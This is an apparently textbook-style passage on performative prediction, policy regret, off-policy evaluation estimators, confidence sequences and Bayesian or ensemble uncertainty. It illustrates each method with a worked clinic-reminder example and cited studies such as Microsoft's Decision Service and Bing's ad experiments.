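An engineer can update a model many times before releasing it, and people react only to the released version. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two release schedules. *Greedy deploy* takes one gradient step after each new case and releases the updated model immediately. *Lazy deploy* takes many steps on data from the current version before releasing the next. The number of steps before the k-th new version grows in proportion to k^α, where the engineer chooses α.

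Both schedules converge to the stable model if ε is below γ/β. To reduce the expected squared distance from that model to δ, greedy deploy needs on the order of 1/δ deployments and lazy deploy about 1/δ^(1/α). If δ is 0.01 and α is 2, and constants are ignored, greedy deploy needs 100 deployments and lazy deploy needs 10. But lazy deploy uses more data, about 1,000 cases compared with 100. If α is 1 or less, lazy deploy doesn't reduce the order of the number of deployments.

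Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the lazy count as 1/δ^α, which would be 10,000 deployments in this example. The correct exponent is 1/α, as in the 2020 paper. By that paper's theorem, the squared distance falls roughly as 1/k^α after k deployments, and setting this equal to δ gives k = 1/δ^(1/α).

Fewer deployments can also be easier on users. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that adapting to a new model places a burden on society, though they don't measure it. A borrower who closes a credit card to suit one scoring rule may regret it when the bank changes the rule. If every new version requires the same effort from users, 10 versions require a tenth as much as 100. But if the effort depends on the size of the change, many small changes may require no more effort than a few large ones.

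In tests on artificial data and in the loan simulation, greedy deploy did better when people reacted weakly and lazy deploy did better when they reacted strongly. But in the artificial data, a higher estimate raised the outcome. On the road where congestion is 1 − 1.5θ, a higher θ lowers congestion. Training almost to completion before each deployment would reproduce the diverging column of the table there, while small greedy steps would settle. Changing the system cautiously could mean changing it by less or changing it less often, but only making smaller changes works in this example.

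### Populations with memory

People may still be reacting to an old model, but the distribution map assumes that they respond only to the current one. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) let the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. In one version, some groups hear about a new lending rule immediately, while others respond to rules from several rounds ago. In another, a fixed share of the population catches up in each round, so the influence of old models fades gradually.

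Convergence is harder to guarantee when new data depend on the previous data as well as the model. If ε limits how strongly the new data respond to both, Brown and colleagues' guarantee requires ε(1 + β/γ) to be below 1. With squared error, ε must be below 0.5, compared with below 1 when the previous data have no effect.

They show why with an outcome equal to 1 + ε × (previous outcome) + ε × (current forecast). If ε is 0.6, each round of retraining moves the forecast 1.2 times as far as the one before, so the forecast diverges. Without the previous-outcome term, each move would be only 0.6 times as long as the last, and the forecast would settle.

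Brown and colleagues also study *delayed retraining*, which keeps a model in place until the population has settled and only then retrains. Delayed retraining doesn't fix the problem in this example. If the forecast stays at θ, the outcome eventually settles at 2.5 + 1.5θ, which is again a self-reinforcing response with a slope of 1.5. In a one-round test, the measured slope would be 0.6, and retraining would look safe.

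In a loan simulation with three groups, Brown and colleagues found that delaying retraining reduced the number of retraining runs when reactions were weak or moderate, but always increased the total number of rounds. It improved fairness only slightly. With a moderate reaction, the group that learned of new rules first received 2.37% more favorable predictions than the slowest group over the first ten rounds under ordinary retraining, and 2.09% more under delayed retraining.

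### Policy regret

Ordinary regret judges every alternative on the history that actually came about, which can be badly misleading when the population has memory. Suppose a clinic chooses between a gentle and an urgent text. Its patients talk to one another, so each text affects how they respond to the next one. These are the attendance rates:

| Previous text | Gentle text now | Urgent text now |
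|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 60% | 70% |
| Urgent | 30% | 40% |

Over 10,000 texts, a clinic that always sends the gentle text brings in about 6,000 patients, and one that always sends the urgent text brings in about 4,000. But the clinic that always sends urgent texts has no ordinary regret, because switching to a gentle text after an urgent one would lower attendance from 40% to 30%. The clinic that always sends gentle texts has a regret of about 1,000 patients, because sending an urgent text instead would have raised attendance by ten percentage points each time.

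*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposes *policy regret* instead, which compares the learner's total with what it would have earned by using one fixed action from the start, including the effects of all the reactions to that action. By this measure, always sending urgent texts has a regret of about 2,000 and always sending gentle ones has none.

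An algorithm with a good guarantee on ordinary regret can therefore do badly. With two options and 10,000 rounds, Exp3's bound on that regret is about 167. Each gentle text adds 0.1 to ordinary regret, so Exp3 can send at most about 1,670 gentle texts on average and must send urgent texts more than 80% of the time.

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low in every environment, because a single early action may have permanent effects. Suppose a clinic can choose from five reminders, and one of them, if sent first, offends the community so much that nobody ever attends again. If any of the other four is sent first, everyone attends. A clinic that picks its first reminder at random loses about 2,000 of 10,000 patients on average. Its ordinary regret is zero, because every reminder does equally well after the first one is sent.

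If past actions matter only for a limited time, the clinic can learn in batches. It sends the same text 25 times, gives Exp3 the average result, then lets Exp3 choose the text for the next batch. An urgent batch after a gentle one starts at 70% but averages about 41%, while a gentle batch after an urgent one starts at 30% but averages about 59%. The results Exp3 receives now favor the gentle text.

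For this example, the proof by Arora and colleagues bounds policy regret at about 1,230. About 830 of that is Exp3's ordinary regret over 400 batches, multiplied by the 25 texts in each batch. The other 400 allows for one misleading result at the start of every batch. The clinic would bring in at least about 4,770 patients on average, compared with 4,000 if it always sent urgent texts.

With the best batch length, the bound grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. The clinic doesn't need to know exactly how long the effects of a text last, but the guarantee holds only if each batch lasts longer than those effects.

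## Estimating an untried policy from logged decisions

A clinic that updates its reminder policy once a month would like to know how a new policy will perform before adopting it, but its log of past decisions comes from a different policy. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates one policy's value from another policy's records. It works best if the *logging policy*, the one that produced the records, was partly random.

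Suppose the clinic sends its default reminder to 90% of patients and each of the four alternatives to 2.5%. Out of 10,000 patients, about 4,950 come in, only 50 fewer than if everyone got the default, and the clinic gets about 250 results for each alternative. It wants to know what would happen if it always sent the best alternative, which brings in 60% of patients.

### Reweighting the log

Each record needs four entries: the case, the action, the probability with which the logging policy chose that action, and the reward. *Inverse propensity weighting* ("propensity" is the statistical term for that probability) multiplies each reward by a weight,

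w = (probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the logging policy),

and averages the products over all the records. For a policy that always sends the best reminder, the weight is 1 / 0.025 = 40 on records of that reminder and 0 on all others. About 150 of the 250 patients who got it attended, so the estimate is 150 × 40 / 10,000 = 0.6.

The proof that this estimate is right on average takes one line. For a given case, let μ(a) be the probability that the logging policy chooses action a, π(a) the probability under the new policy, and r(a) the expected reward. The expected weighted reward is

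Σ μ(a) × [π(a) / μ(a)] × r(a) = Σ π(a) × r(a),

which is what the new policy would earn on that case. Averaging over cases gives its value. Exp3 divides by probabilities for the same reason. The clinic needs no model of how patients respond, but the cancellation fails if μ(a) is zero for an action the new policy would take.

Estimates from a log that omits the probabilities can be badly wrong. Suppose half of 10,000 patients are regulars, 80% of whom attend after the best reminder, and half are newcomers, 40% of whom do. The logging policy sends that reminder to 4% of regulars and 1% of newcomers. Of the 250 recipients, 200 are regulars and 50 are newcomers, and 180 attend. The raw attendance rate is 72%, but if everyone received the reminder, it would be 60%. Dividing each group's attendances by its probability of receiving the reminder gives the correct estimate, (160 / 0.04 + 20 / 0.01)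 / 10,000 = 0.6.

The clinic could try to estimate the missing probabilities by counting how often each group got each reminder. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) develops a method for this situation and warns that methods built for known probabilities can lose their guarantees when the probabilities are estimated. Counting also fails if the choice depended on something that wasn't recorded, like the judge's impression of a defendant in court.

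Missing rewards cause a similar problem. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that gaps in a log can bias the estimate if they depend on the outcome. If the clinic lost half its records of missed appointments, the best reminder would appear to work for 150 of 200 patients, or 75%. The paper's method corrects for this bias by also weighting each record by the inverse of its estimated chance of remaining in the log.

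### Microsoft's Decision Service

Collecting all four entries correctly is harder than it sounds. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that runs a continuous loop:

1. *Explore.* A software library inside the application receives a case, draws an action at random from the current policy's probabilities, and immediately sends the case, action and probability to the log under a unique key.
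2. *Log.* When a reward arrives with the same key, the service joins it to the decision. It waits a fixed time for every decision, and enters a default such as 0 if nothing arrives.
3. *Learn.* A learning program updates the policy from the completed records. It can also estimate the value of other policies as the data come in.
4. *Deploy.* The service stores the new policy, and the library downloads it for the next decisions.

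The fixed wait prevents a bias toward actions that produce results sooner. Without it, a news site could favor "clickbait" articles because their clicks arrive first. Immediate logging is needed because other software may later change the facts about a case or override the action. If an editor always pins a certain story but the log lists its probability as 2.5%, each of those records gets a weight of 40 instead of the correct 1.

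Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on a day of data from MSN, Microsoft's news site. They trained policies on 80% of the records and compared the estimated performance on those records with the estimate on the other 20%. With correct data, the two estimates agreed to within 5%. When they overrode 10% of the training actions but left the original probabilities in place, the estimates differed by a factor of 3. When they included the chosen action among the facts about the case, the estimates differed by a factor of 8.7.

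The service also did well in live use. On MSN, A/B tests, which assign users at random to one system or another, compared it with the editors' ordering, which had beaten earlier attempts at machine learning. The service raised the click rate by more than 25% on one section of the homepage and by 5.3% on a busier one, even though it explored in a third of its decisions. At Complex, a media site, the improvement over editors was more than 30%. TrackRevenue, which chooses landing pages for advertisements, earned 18% more with the service than with a bandit algorithm that ignored the facts of each case, which gives some idea of how much using those facts helped. The improvements over editors reflect the combined effects of exploration, learning and frequent updates.

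On MSN, a policy trained on one day's data achieved 73% of the click rate of a freshly trained policy the next day, and 46% the day after that. An estimate from a log can therefore be accurate for the period the log covers but a poor forecast of later performance.

Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how a pilot called the Custom Decision Service led to a commercial product, Azure Personalizer. Personalizer's retirement date is October 1, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Ending Support in 2026*.

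### Reducing the noise

In the clinic's estimate, each record contributes 40 with a probability of 1.5% and 0 otherwise. The standard error over 10,000 records is about 0.049, so a rough 95% range runs from 0.50 to 0.70, which barely separates the best reminder from the default. If the clinic had sent the best reminder to all 10,000 patients, the standard error would have been 0.005. Matching that precision from the log would take almost a million records.

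The noise gets worse if some probabilities are tiny. Suppose 1% of patients had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the best reminder. If one of them gets it and attends, that record adds 10,000 / 10,000 = 1 to the estimate, raising it from about 0.6 to an impossible 1.6. Such records are rare, but the chance of one raises the standard error to 0.091.

*Clipping* limits the weights, either by capping them or, as in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), by setting any weight above a chosen limit to zero. If the clinic discards weights above 1,000, the standard error falls to 0.048, but the estimate is 0.006 too low on average. Even without knowing the true success rate, the clinic can tell that this bias is at most 0.01, because the discarded cases make up 1% of the new policy's decisions and each has a reward of at most 1. More records reduce the random error but not the bias,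 which only more exploration can remove.

*Self-normalization* divides the sum of the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records. Suppose that by chance the best reminder went to 275 patients, of whom 165 attended. Plain weighting gives 165 × 40 / 10,000 = 0.66, because the reminder is overrepresented in the log. The average weight is 1.1 when it should be about 1, and dividing by it returns the estimate to 0.6. Self-normalization also reduces the standard error from 0.049 to 0.031. It generally introduces some bias in small samples, which disappears as the log grows.

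Self-normalization also prevents a serious error when an algorithm uses a log to search for the best policy. Swaminathan and Joachims give an example in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, restated here with 1,000 kinds of case and 1,000 actions. The right action earns 2 and every other action earns 1. The logging policy chooses uniformly at random, and no kind of case appears twice in the log. Without self-normalization, a policy that repeats every logged action gets an estimated value of at least 1,000, although no policy can earn more than 2. A self-normalized estimate is a weighted average of observed rewards, so it stays between 1 and 2. It can still favor the wrong policy, as any method can when it has little data.

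The *doubly robust* estimator combines weighting with a model that predicts rewards. For each record it computes

(model's predicted reward under the new policy) + w × (actual reward − model's prediction for the logged action).

The model supplies a baseline, and the weighted errors correct it. If the model predicts 0.5 for every reminder, the correction for the best one averages 0.1 and the estimate is again 0.6. The weights now multiply prediction errors, which are usually smaller than the rewards, so the estimate is less noisy.

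| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 0.60 | 0.049 |
| Weights capped at 20 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| Self-normalized | 0.60 | 0.031 |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.032 |
| Model alone, predicts 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Running the policy itself | 0.60 | 0.005 |

Capping works badly here because every relevant record has a weight of 40, so the cap distorts all the evidence instead of a few outliers. The model's estimate has no random error because we fixed its prediction in advance, but that prediction is wrong. Even with a perfect model, the doubly robust estimate would have a standard error of 0.031, because the patients' responses are noisy and only about 250 of them are relevant.

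The name "doubly robust" refers to a formula for the bias. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, show that it is the average of

(1 − true probability / recorded probability) × (model's error).

The bias is zero if either factor is zero. Suppose the log wrongly records the best reminder's probability as 3% and the model predicts 0.5. Plain weighting would also give 0.5, so each method would have an error of 0.1. The doubly robust estimate averages 0.583, an error of 0.017.

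Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public datasets with known answers, hiding every result for each example except that of one randomly chosen action. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the latter was less noisy. The model alone was badly biased because its linear formula fitted the data poorly. The doubly robust estimator's advantage was even larger when they used the estimates to learn new policies. However, they had a perfect record of the probabilities, which live systems often lack.

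### Checks against live experiments

The best way to check an estimate of an untried policy is to run the policy and compare the results. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* describes such a check at Bing, where advertisements needed a minimum score to appear above the search results. For five weeks, the search engine multiplied these minimums by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, on 22 million result pages. From that log, the researchers estimated what would happen if the minimums were about 18% lower. A separate group of pages ran with the lower minimums, and its results closely matched the estimates. The randomization slightly increased the number of ads above the search results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

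*Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) describes a more recent check at Netflix, which wanted to know how much viewing it would lose by removing particular rows of titles from its homepage. The team used a self-normalized estimator, kept probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.9999, and required at least 100 observations per row. Across 11 A/B tests that removed rows, the estimates had an R² of 0.82 with the measured losses, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The agreement is strong, but with only 11 tests, it remains quite uncertain how well the method would do on another row.

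A log can also be used to compare many policies at once. In the earlier example with two age groups, the clinic had 25 ways to assign its five reminders. An A/B test of all 25 would give each about 400 of the 10,000 patients and a standard error of about 0.025. If the clinic instead chose reminders uniformly at random, each policy's choice would match the logged reminder in about 2,000 records, and its self-normalized estimate would have a standard error of about 0.011. But uniform choice would lead to about 400 fewer attendances than the default. With the 90% logging policy, the standard error for a policy that uses only alternatives would be 0.032, larger than in the A/B test.

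*Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) still calls A/B testing the gold standard, but uses weighting to improve it. If two policies often choose the same action, results from users assigned to one policy also provide evidence about the other. The method reduces error substantially when the policies are similar, and reduces to the ordinary comparison of averages when their similarities provide no useful information.

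### Actions the log does not cover

*Coverage* is how often the logging policy took the actions that the new policy would take. The best reminder has thin coverage in the clinic's log, which makes estimates noisy. Having no coverage is a different problem. Suppose the clinic writes a sixth reminder and considers sending it to a random 30% of patients and the default to the rest. The log contains no results for the sixth reminder.

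The default would contribute 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to the policy's value. The new text could work for nobody or for everyone, so it would contribute between 0 and 0.3. The policy's value therefore lies between 0.35 and 0.65, and more records from the same logging policy can't narrow that band. In general, the band's width is the share of decisions without coverage times the range of possible rewards.

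The standard formulas still return a single number, even without any evidence about the new text. Plain weighting gives 0.35, which would be correct if the new text always failed. Self-normalization gives 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5, which would be correct if the new text worked exactly as well as the default.

Plain weighting looks cautious in this example only because failure counts as 0. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, consider rewards between −1 and 0, where plain weighting counts an unlogged action as 0, the best possible reward. A good policy has a value of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, but the bad one takes unlogged actions in 60% of cases. If those actions all earn −1 and its other actions average −0.25, plain weighting estimates the bad policy at 0.4 × −0.25 = −0.1, the same as the good one, even with unlimited data.

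Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to handle actions missing from the log: banning them, predicting their rewards with a model, and allowing only policies that rarely choose them. The third worked particularly well in their tests, but it provides no new information about those actions.

An assumption about how similar cases behave can narrow the range of possible values. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) estimates the part of a policy's value that the log covers by weighting, then bounds the rest by limiting how fast the average reward can change between similar cases. Suppose the clinic has texted only patients aged 70 or under, and the text works for 60% of them at every age. The other 30% of patients are all about 80. Without further assumptions, the value of texting everyone lies between 0.42 and 0.72. If the success rate changes by at most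 one percentage point per year of age, the text works for 50% to 70% of the older patients, and the value lies between 0.57 and 0.63.

Under that assumption, the text beats a default that works half the time. The conclusion holds until the permitted change reaches about 3.3 percentage points per year. Khan and colleagues recommend varying the limit in this way to see how much the answer depends on it. As with the worst-case lending method, the log can't show what the limit should be, but a small trial could.

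The same difficulty arises when an older system always chose the same action for a given case. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori and Ushiku, 2026) proposes adding logs from elsewhere, such as other hospitals that used the missing treatment. The method did much better than existing ones in tests with new actions, little data or no randomness in the local log. But a hospital that relies on other hospitals' data must assume that its own patients respond in a related way.

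### Decisions in sequence

The estimates so far assume that each result depends only on the current case and action. The Bing researchers made this explicit by asking what would have happened without any reaction from users or advertisers. If people do react, the estimate can be badly wrong even when the log is correct.

In the earlier example, an urgent text brings in 70% of patients after a gentle one but only 40% after another urgent one. If the clinic sends urgent texts at random 10% of the time, nine in ten of them follow a gentle text, so their average success rate is 67%. Ordinary weighting would put the success rate of always sending urgent texts at 67%, when it is really 40%.

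The clinic can correct this by weighting pairs of texts. The chance of two urgent texts in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so each of those pairs gets a weight of 100. About 100 of the 10,000 records contain such a pair, and about 40 of those show an attendance, so the estimate becomes 40 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.4. But the estimate now uses only about 100 records, compared with 1,000 before.

For longer sequences, the weights from all the decisions multiply. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show that if the weight for one decision can be as high as C, the error bound for sequences of H decisions grows with the square root of C^H / n, where n is the number of sequences. Suppose the clinic picks between two texts with equal probability and wants to evaluate always sending one of them, so C is 2. One sequence in 1,024 matches the new policy when there are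 ten decisions per patient, and about one in a million when there are twenty.

This "curse of horizon" can come from the method even when the problem is easy. If earlier texts had no effect on later results, the clinic could ignore the order and average the results for each text. From 10,000 sequences of ten decisions, it would have about 50,000 results for each text. When earlier decisions matter, other methods estimate the future reward from each combination of state and action, where the state summarizes the patient's history. They can avoid the exponential growth if the state includes everything relevant about the past, the log covers the states and actions the new policy would reach, and the model is flexible enough to represent those future rewards.

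Without such a model, small policy changes are much easier to evaluate than large ones. If the new policy raises the probability of one text from 50% to 55%, C is 1.1, and the largest possible weight after ten decisions is about 2.6 instead of 1,024. An engineer may therefore prefer a small update because they can predict its effects from existing data, even if a larger update would turn out better.

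## Representing what is known about untried policies

An estimate of a policy's value is hard to use without some idea of how wrong it could be. Suppose the clinic has sent its default reminder to 9,000 patients, of whom 4,500 attended, and a trial reminder to ten patients, of whom six attended. It has also written a reminder that it has never sent. Without other information, it might estimate a 50% success rate for both the default and the untried reminder. The estimate for the default is unlikely to be off by more than a percentage point or two, but the estimate for the untried reminder is a guess, since the clinic has no data on it.

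### Noise and ignorance

The clinic can't tell whether the next patient will attend, whichever reminder it sends. For the default reminder, the uncertainty is *noise*. Patients differ, and another 9,000 records would leave the next outcome just as uncertain. For the untried reminder, part of the uncertainty is *ignorance* of its success rate, which more data would remove. Statisticians call noise aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance epistemic uncertainty.

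Predicting the outcomes of several patients together, rather than one alone, can separate noise from ignorance. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with two coins in *The Neural Testbed*. One is fair, and the other either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. Each has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but the chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the unfair one. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should toss the unfair coin first, keep tossing it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair one. Over 100 tosses, this produces about 75 heads on average, compared with 50 from the fair coin alone.

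Suppose half of the many patients sent a default reminder have attended their appointments, while every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely for an untried reminder. The next patient has a 1/2 chance of attending with either reminder, but the chance that the next two both attend is 1/3 with the untried reminder and about 1/4 with the default. If the first attends, the second's chance rises to 2/3 with the untried reminder but barely changes with the default.

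### Intervals that survive repeated checks

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which puts the default's rate between 49% and 51%. The 95% guarantee assumes that the clinic chose the number of patients in advance and computed the interval once. An online system recomputes the interval after every record, and the chance that *all* its intervals contain the true rate is much lower than 95%.

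The average over 10,000 patients depends almost entirely on those who came after the first 100, so its error is nearly independent of the error at 100. Each hundredfold increase in patients therefore adds a nearly independent 5% chance that the interval excludes the true rate, and the intervals in between add further chances. If patients keep arriving indefinitely, some interval will exclude the true rate with probability one. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the error after t patients keeps returning to about √(2 ln ln t) standard errors, which eventually exceeds 1.96 or any other fixed number. By a normal approximation, a clinic that checks continually from the 100th patient to the 10,000th has about a 50% chance of getting at least one interval that excludes the true rate. By the millionth patient, the chance is about 73%.

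A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however long the series runs. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967 and gives several ways to construct confidence sequences.

One classical construction uses an imaginary gambler. For each candidate success rate p, the gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on every patient's outcome at odds that would be fair if p were the true rate. If p is the true rate, the gambler has no edge, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the stake *ever* grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. The clinic can therefore rule out any p for which the stake has reached 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever ruling out the true rate. If the gambler divides the stake evenly among strategies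 suited to each possible success rate, then after n patients the clinic keeps every p that would produce exactly the observed number of successes with probability at least 1 / (20 × (n + 1)).

This gives 48% to 52% for the default, 19% to 92% for the trial reminder, and 0% to 100% for the untried one. The intervals are wider than the usual ones because they have to hold at every check. For a reminder that succeeds exactly half the time, they compare as follows:

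| Patients | Usual 95% interval | Confidence sequence | Confidence horizon, 100 to 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.098 | ±0.16 | ±0.15 |
| 1,000 | ±0.031 | ±0.056 | ±0.048 |
| 10,000 | ±0.0098 | ±0.019 | ±0.015 |

The last column applies a method from *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026). A clinic that knows it will see at most 10,000 patients doesn't need protection beyond that point, so it can use narrower intervals. These intervals extend about 3.1 standard errors each way throughout, but the guarantee is only approximate and requires a reasonably large starting sample.

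No confidence sequence can keep shrinking faster than √(ln ln t / t). One of Howard and colleagues' formulas matches that rate, but they note that slower-shrinking sequences like the gambler's may be preferable in practice. *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B-testing and best-arm identification* (2019) proves the corresponding limit for quantiles, such as the median waiting time. With probability one, the data will cross any band that shrinks faster.

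Adobe's commercial A/B testing platform uses a large-sample form of confidence sequences from *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021). *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) reports 10,000 simulated tests between two identical options. With repeated checking, the usual test's false-alarm rate approached 100%, while the confidence sequence's rate stayed below 5%.

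Maharaj and colleagues also reanalyzed 2,089 real tests. Repeated checks with the usual test showed a significant difference in 901 of them, and the confidence sequence showed one in only 593 of those 901. They treat the other 308 as evidence of false conclusions, but nobody knows the true effects. The confidence sequence needs two to three times as much data as a well-planned fixed test to detect an effect equally reliably, so some of the 308 differences were probably real.

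### Policies and models not yet ruled out

A clinic comparing several policies can use the intervals to keep a list of those that could still be the best. In *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, Molitor (2026) divides the 5% error allowance among the policies and drops a policy once its upper limit falls below another policy's lower limit. The probability of ever dropping the best policy is at most 5%. The clinic would keep all three reminders for now, because their upper limits are all above the highest lower limit, which is about 48%.

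The policies on the list need not have been used. Molitor reweights logged decisions using a method from *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022), which builds confidence sequences from the logs of a system that keeps adapting. In an experiment with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria, researchers compared eight ways to reduce the sharing of misinformation. Molitor's analysis eliminates video training and one set of fact-checking tips after about 1,000 users, two more policies by about 11,000, and the control, which did nothing, at about 13,000. An accuracy prompt, a pledge and a set of tips from Facebook remained. The original study named the prompt and the Facebook tips as the most effective, but Molitor could not rule out the pledge from the data.

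The number of records needed to find the best policy grows roughly with the inverse square of its lead over the runner-up, so halving the lead requires about four times as many records. It grows only logarithmically as policies are added. In simulations, continual monitoring needed about 20% fewer records than a fixed design when the lead was 25% larger than the analyst had planned for, and 60% to 80% fewer when the lead was two to three times larger than planned.

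A *set of models* records how the values of different policies are connected, which separate intervals leave out. In the earlier example of two reminders whose success rates add up to 110%, the set contains only pairs of rates with that sum, so if one rate is between 48% and 52%, the other is between 58% and 62%.

A set doesn't show which of its models are more likely. To compare them, the learner needs a probability for each.

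### Posterior distributions

A *posterior distribution* supplies those probabilities. The clinic starts with a *prior*, its distribution over possible success rates before it sees any data. It multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the probability of the observed results at that rate, then rescales so that the total is 1. If all rates start out equally likely, the posterior mean after s successes in n sends is (s + 1) / (n + 2). In this table, spread means the standard deviation of the posterior:

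| Reminder | Successes | Posterior mean | Spread | Chance of being the best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4,500 of 9,000 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 14% |
| Trial | 6 of 10 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 47% |
| Untried | none | 0.50 | 0.29 | 39% |

The trial reminder has a 0.73 probability of beating a default with a 50% success rate. The untried reminder has the same expected success rate as the default, but is almost three times as likely to be the best of the three because its true success rate could be very high.

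These figures depend on the prior, especially where data are scarce. Suppose experience with similar texts suggests that most of them work about half the time, and the clinic gives that experience the weight of 100 earlier patients. The chance that the trial reminder beats the default then falls from 0.73 to about 0.58, while the posterior for the default hardly changes.

A posterior's guarantee also differs from that of a confidence sequence. If the prior is right, 95% posterior intervals contain the true success rate 95% of the time on average over the rates the prior allows, but they may do so less often at a particular rate. In the Adobe simulations, a Bayesian rule that stopped once the expected loss was small enough raised false alarms in more than 5% of tests. Maharaj and colleagues point out that such methods aren't designed to control this error. The Bayes factor compares how well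 two hypotheses predicted the data, and the gambler's stake in the earlier construction is an example. A rule based on the Bayes factor did control false alarms in the simulations.

### Uncertainty about several policies at once

The table treats the three reminders as unrelated. In most systems, a result for one action also provides information about others, so the posterior has to cover all the actions jointly.

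Suppose two numbers describe each reminder: how much information it gives about the appointment and how much it gives about getting to the clinic. A reminder's value, relative to some baseline, is the sum of the two numbers, each multiplied by its own unknown weight. Before any data is collected, each weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The noise in each result also has a variance of 1.

The clinic tries the reminder (1, 0) nine times. Each trial adds 1 to the precision of the first weight, which is 1 divided by its variance. The precision rises from 1 to 10 and the variance falls to 0.1. The trials provide no information about the other weight, so the variance for the reminder (0, 1) stays at 1. For a mixed reminder, (0.6, 0.8), the variance is

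0.6² × 0.1 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.676,

or about 0.68, down from 1. Nine results for one reminder have removed about a third of the variance for another that the clinic has never sent.

Comparisons between policies can change even more. The value of (0.6, 0.8) minus that of (0, 1) is 0.6 times the first weight minus 0.2 times the second. The variance of this difference is 0.36 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.076, a spread of 0.28. The clinic can therefore have a fairly good idea which of two untried reminders is better without knowing how well either works. If it treated the two values as independent, it would add their variances and get 1.676, a spread of 1.29.

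The connections also affect what to test next. One trial of (0.6, 0.8) would cut the variance for (0, 1) from 1 to about 0.62, but another trial of (1, 0) would leave it unchanged.

### Ensembles of networks

Exact posteriors are practical only for simple models. For neural networks, engineers often use an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained networks, and treat their disagreement as a measure of ignorance. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble on data from only one of two actions. The networks' disagreement was about ten times as large for the action missing from the data as for the one included.

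This works only if something makes the networks' predictions differ. *Bootstrapping* trains each network on a different random resample of the records. For the trial reminder, averages from such resamples have a spread of about 0.15, close to the posterior's 0.14. But if the clinic had sent the reminder to only one patient, who attended, every resample would show a perfect record, and the networks would all predict a success rate of 100%.

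A *randomized prior* keeps the networks' predictions different where data are missing. Each network's output is the sum of a trainable part and a fixed random part. Training adjusts the trainable part so that the sum fits the records, but the fixed parts still differ away from the records.

In the two-feature example, a version of this method reproduces the exact posterior. Each member of the ensemble draws its starting weights from the prior, adds fresh random noise to the recorded results, and fits them with a penalty for moving away from its starting weights. After nine trials of (1, 0), its first weight is

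(starting weight + sum of the nine noisy results) / 10.

This has a variance of (1 + 9) / 100 = 0.1 across members. The other weight never changes, so its variance stays at 1. If the penalty pulled every member toward zero instead, that weight would be exactly zero in all of them, and the ensemble would show no uncertainty about (0, 1), which had never been tried.

Large ensembles take a lot of compute because each member is trained separately. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a single network with an extra random input, called an index. Each index value gives one plausible set of predictions, and varying the index shows how much the plausible sets differ. The paper's *epinet* is a small network that takes the index and the internal features of a large network, then adds a correction to the large network's output. Part of the epinet is a fixed random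 prior. The large network runs only once per case, however many index values the system tries. Osband and colleagues prove that the method approaches the exact posterior for a linear model with normally distributed noise, but have no such proof for deep networks.

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies an epinet to learning from a fixed log. The epinet's trainable part can learn the remaining uncertainty where the log has plenty of data, and its fixed part supplies it where data are sparse.

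### Testing joint predictions

*The Neural Testbed* compares these methods on simulated problems in which a small random neural network assigns one of two labels to each input. Each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 examples, then predicts either one new label or ten together. The loss is the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities.

| Method | Loss for one label | Loss for ten labels together |
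|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with randomized priors | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Slow simulation of the posterior | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods score almost the same on single labels. On ten labels, a plain ensemble is barely better than one network, while randomized priors reduce the loss by about a quarter. The simulation does best but needs orders of magnitude more computation.

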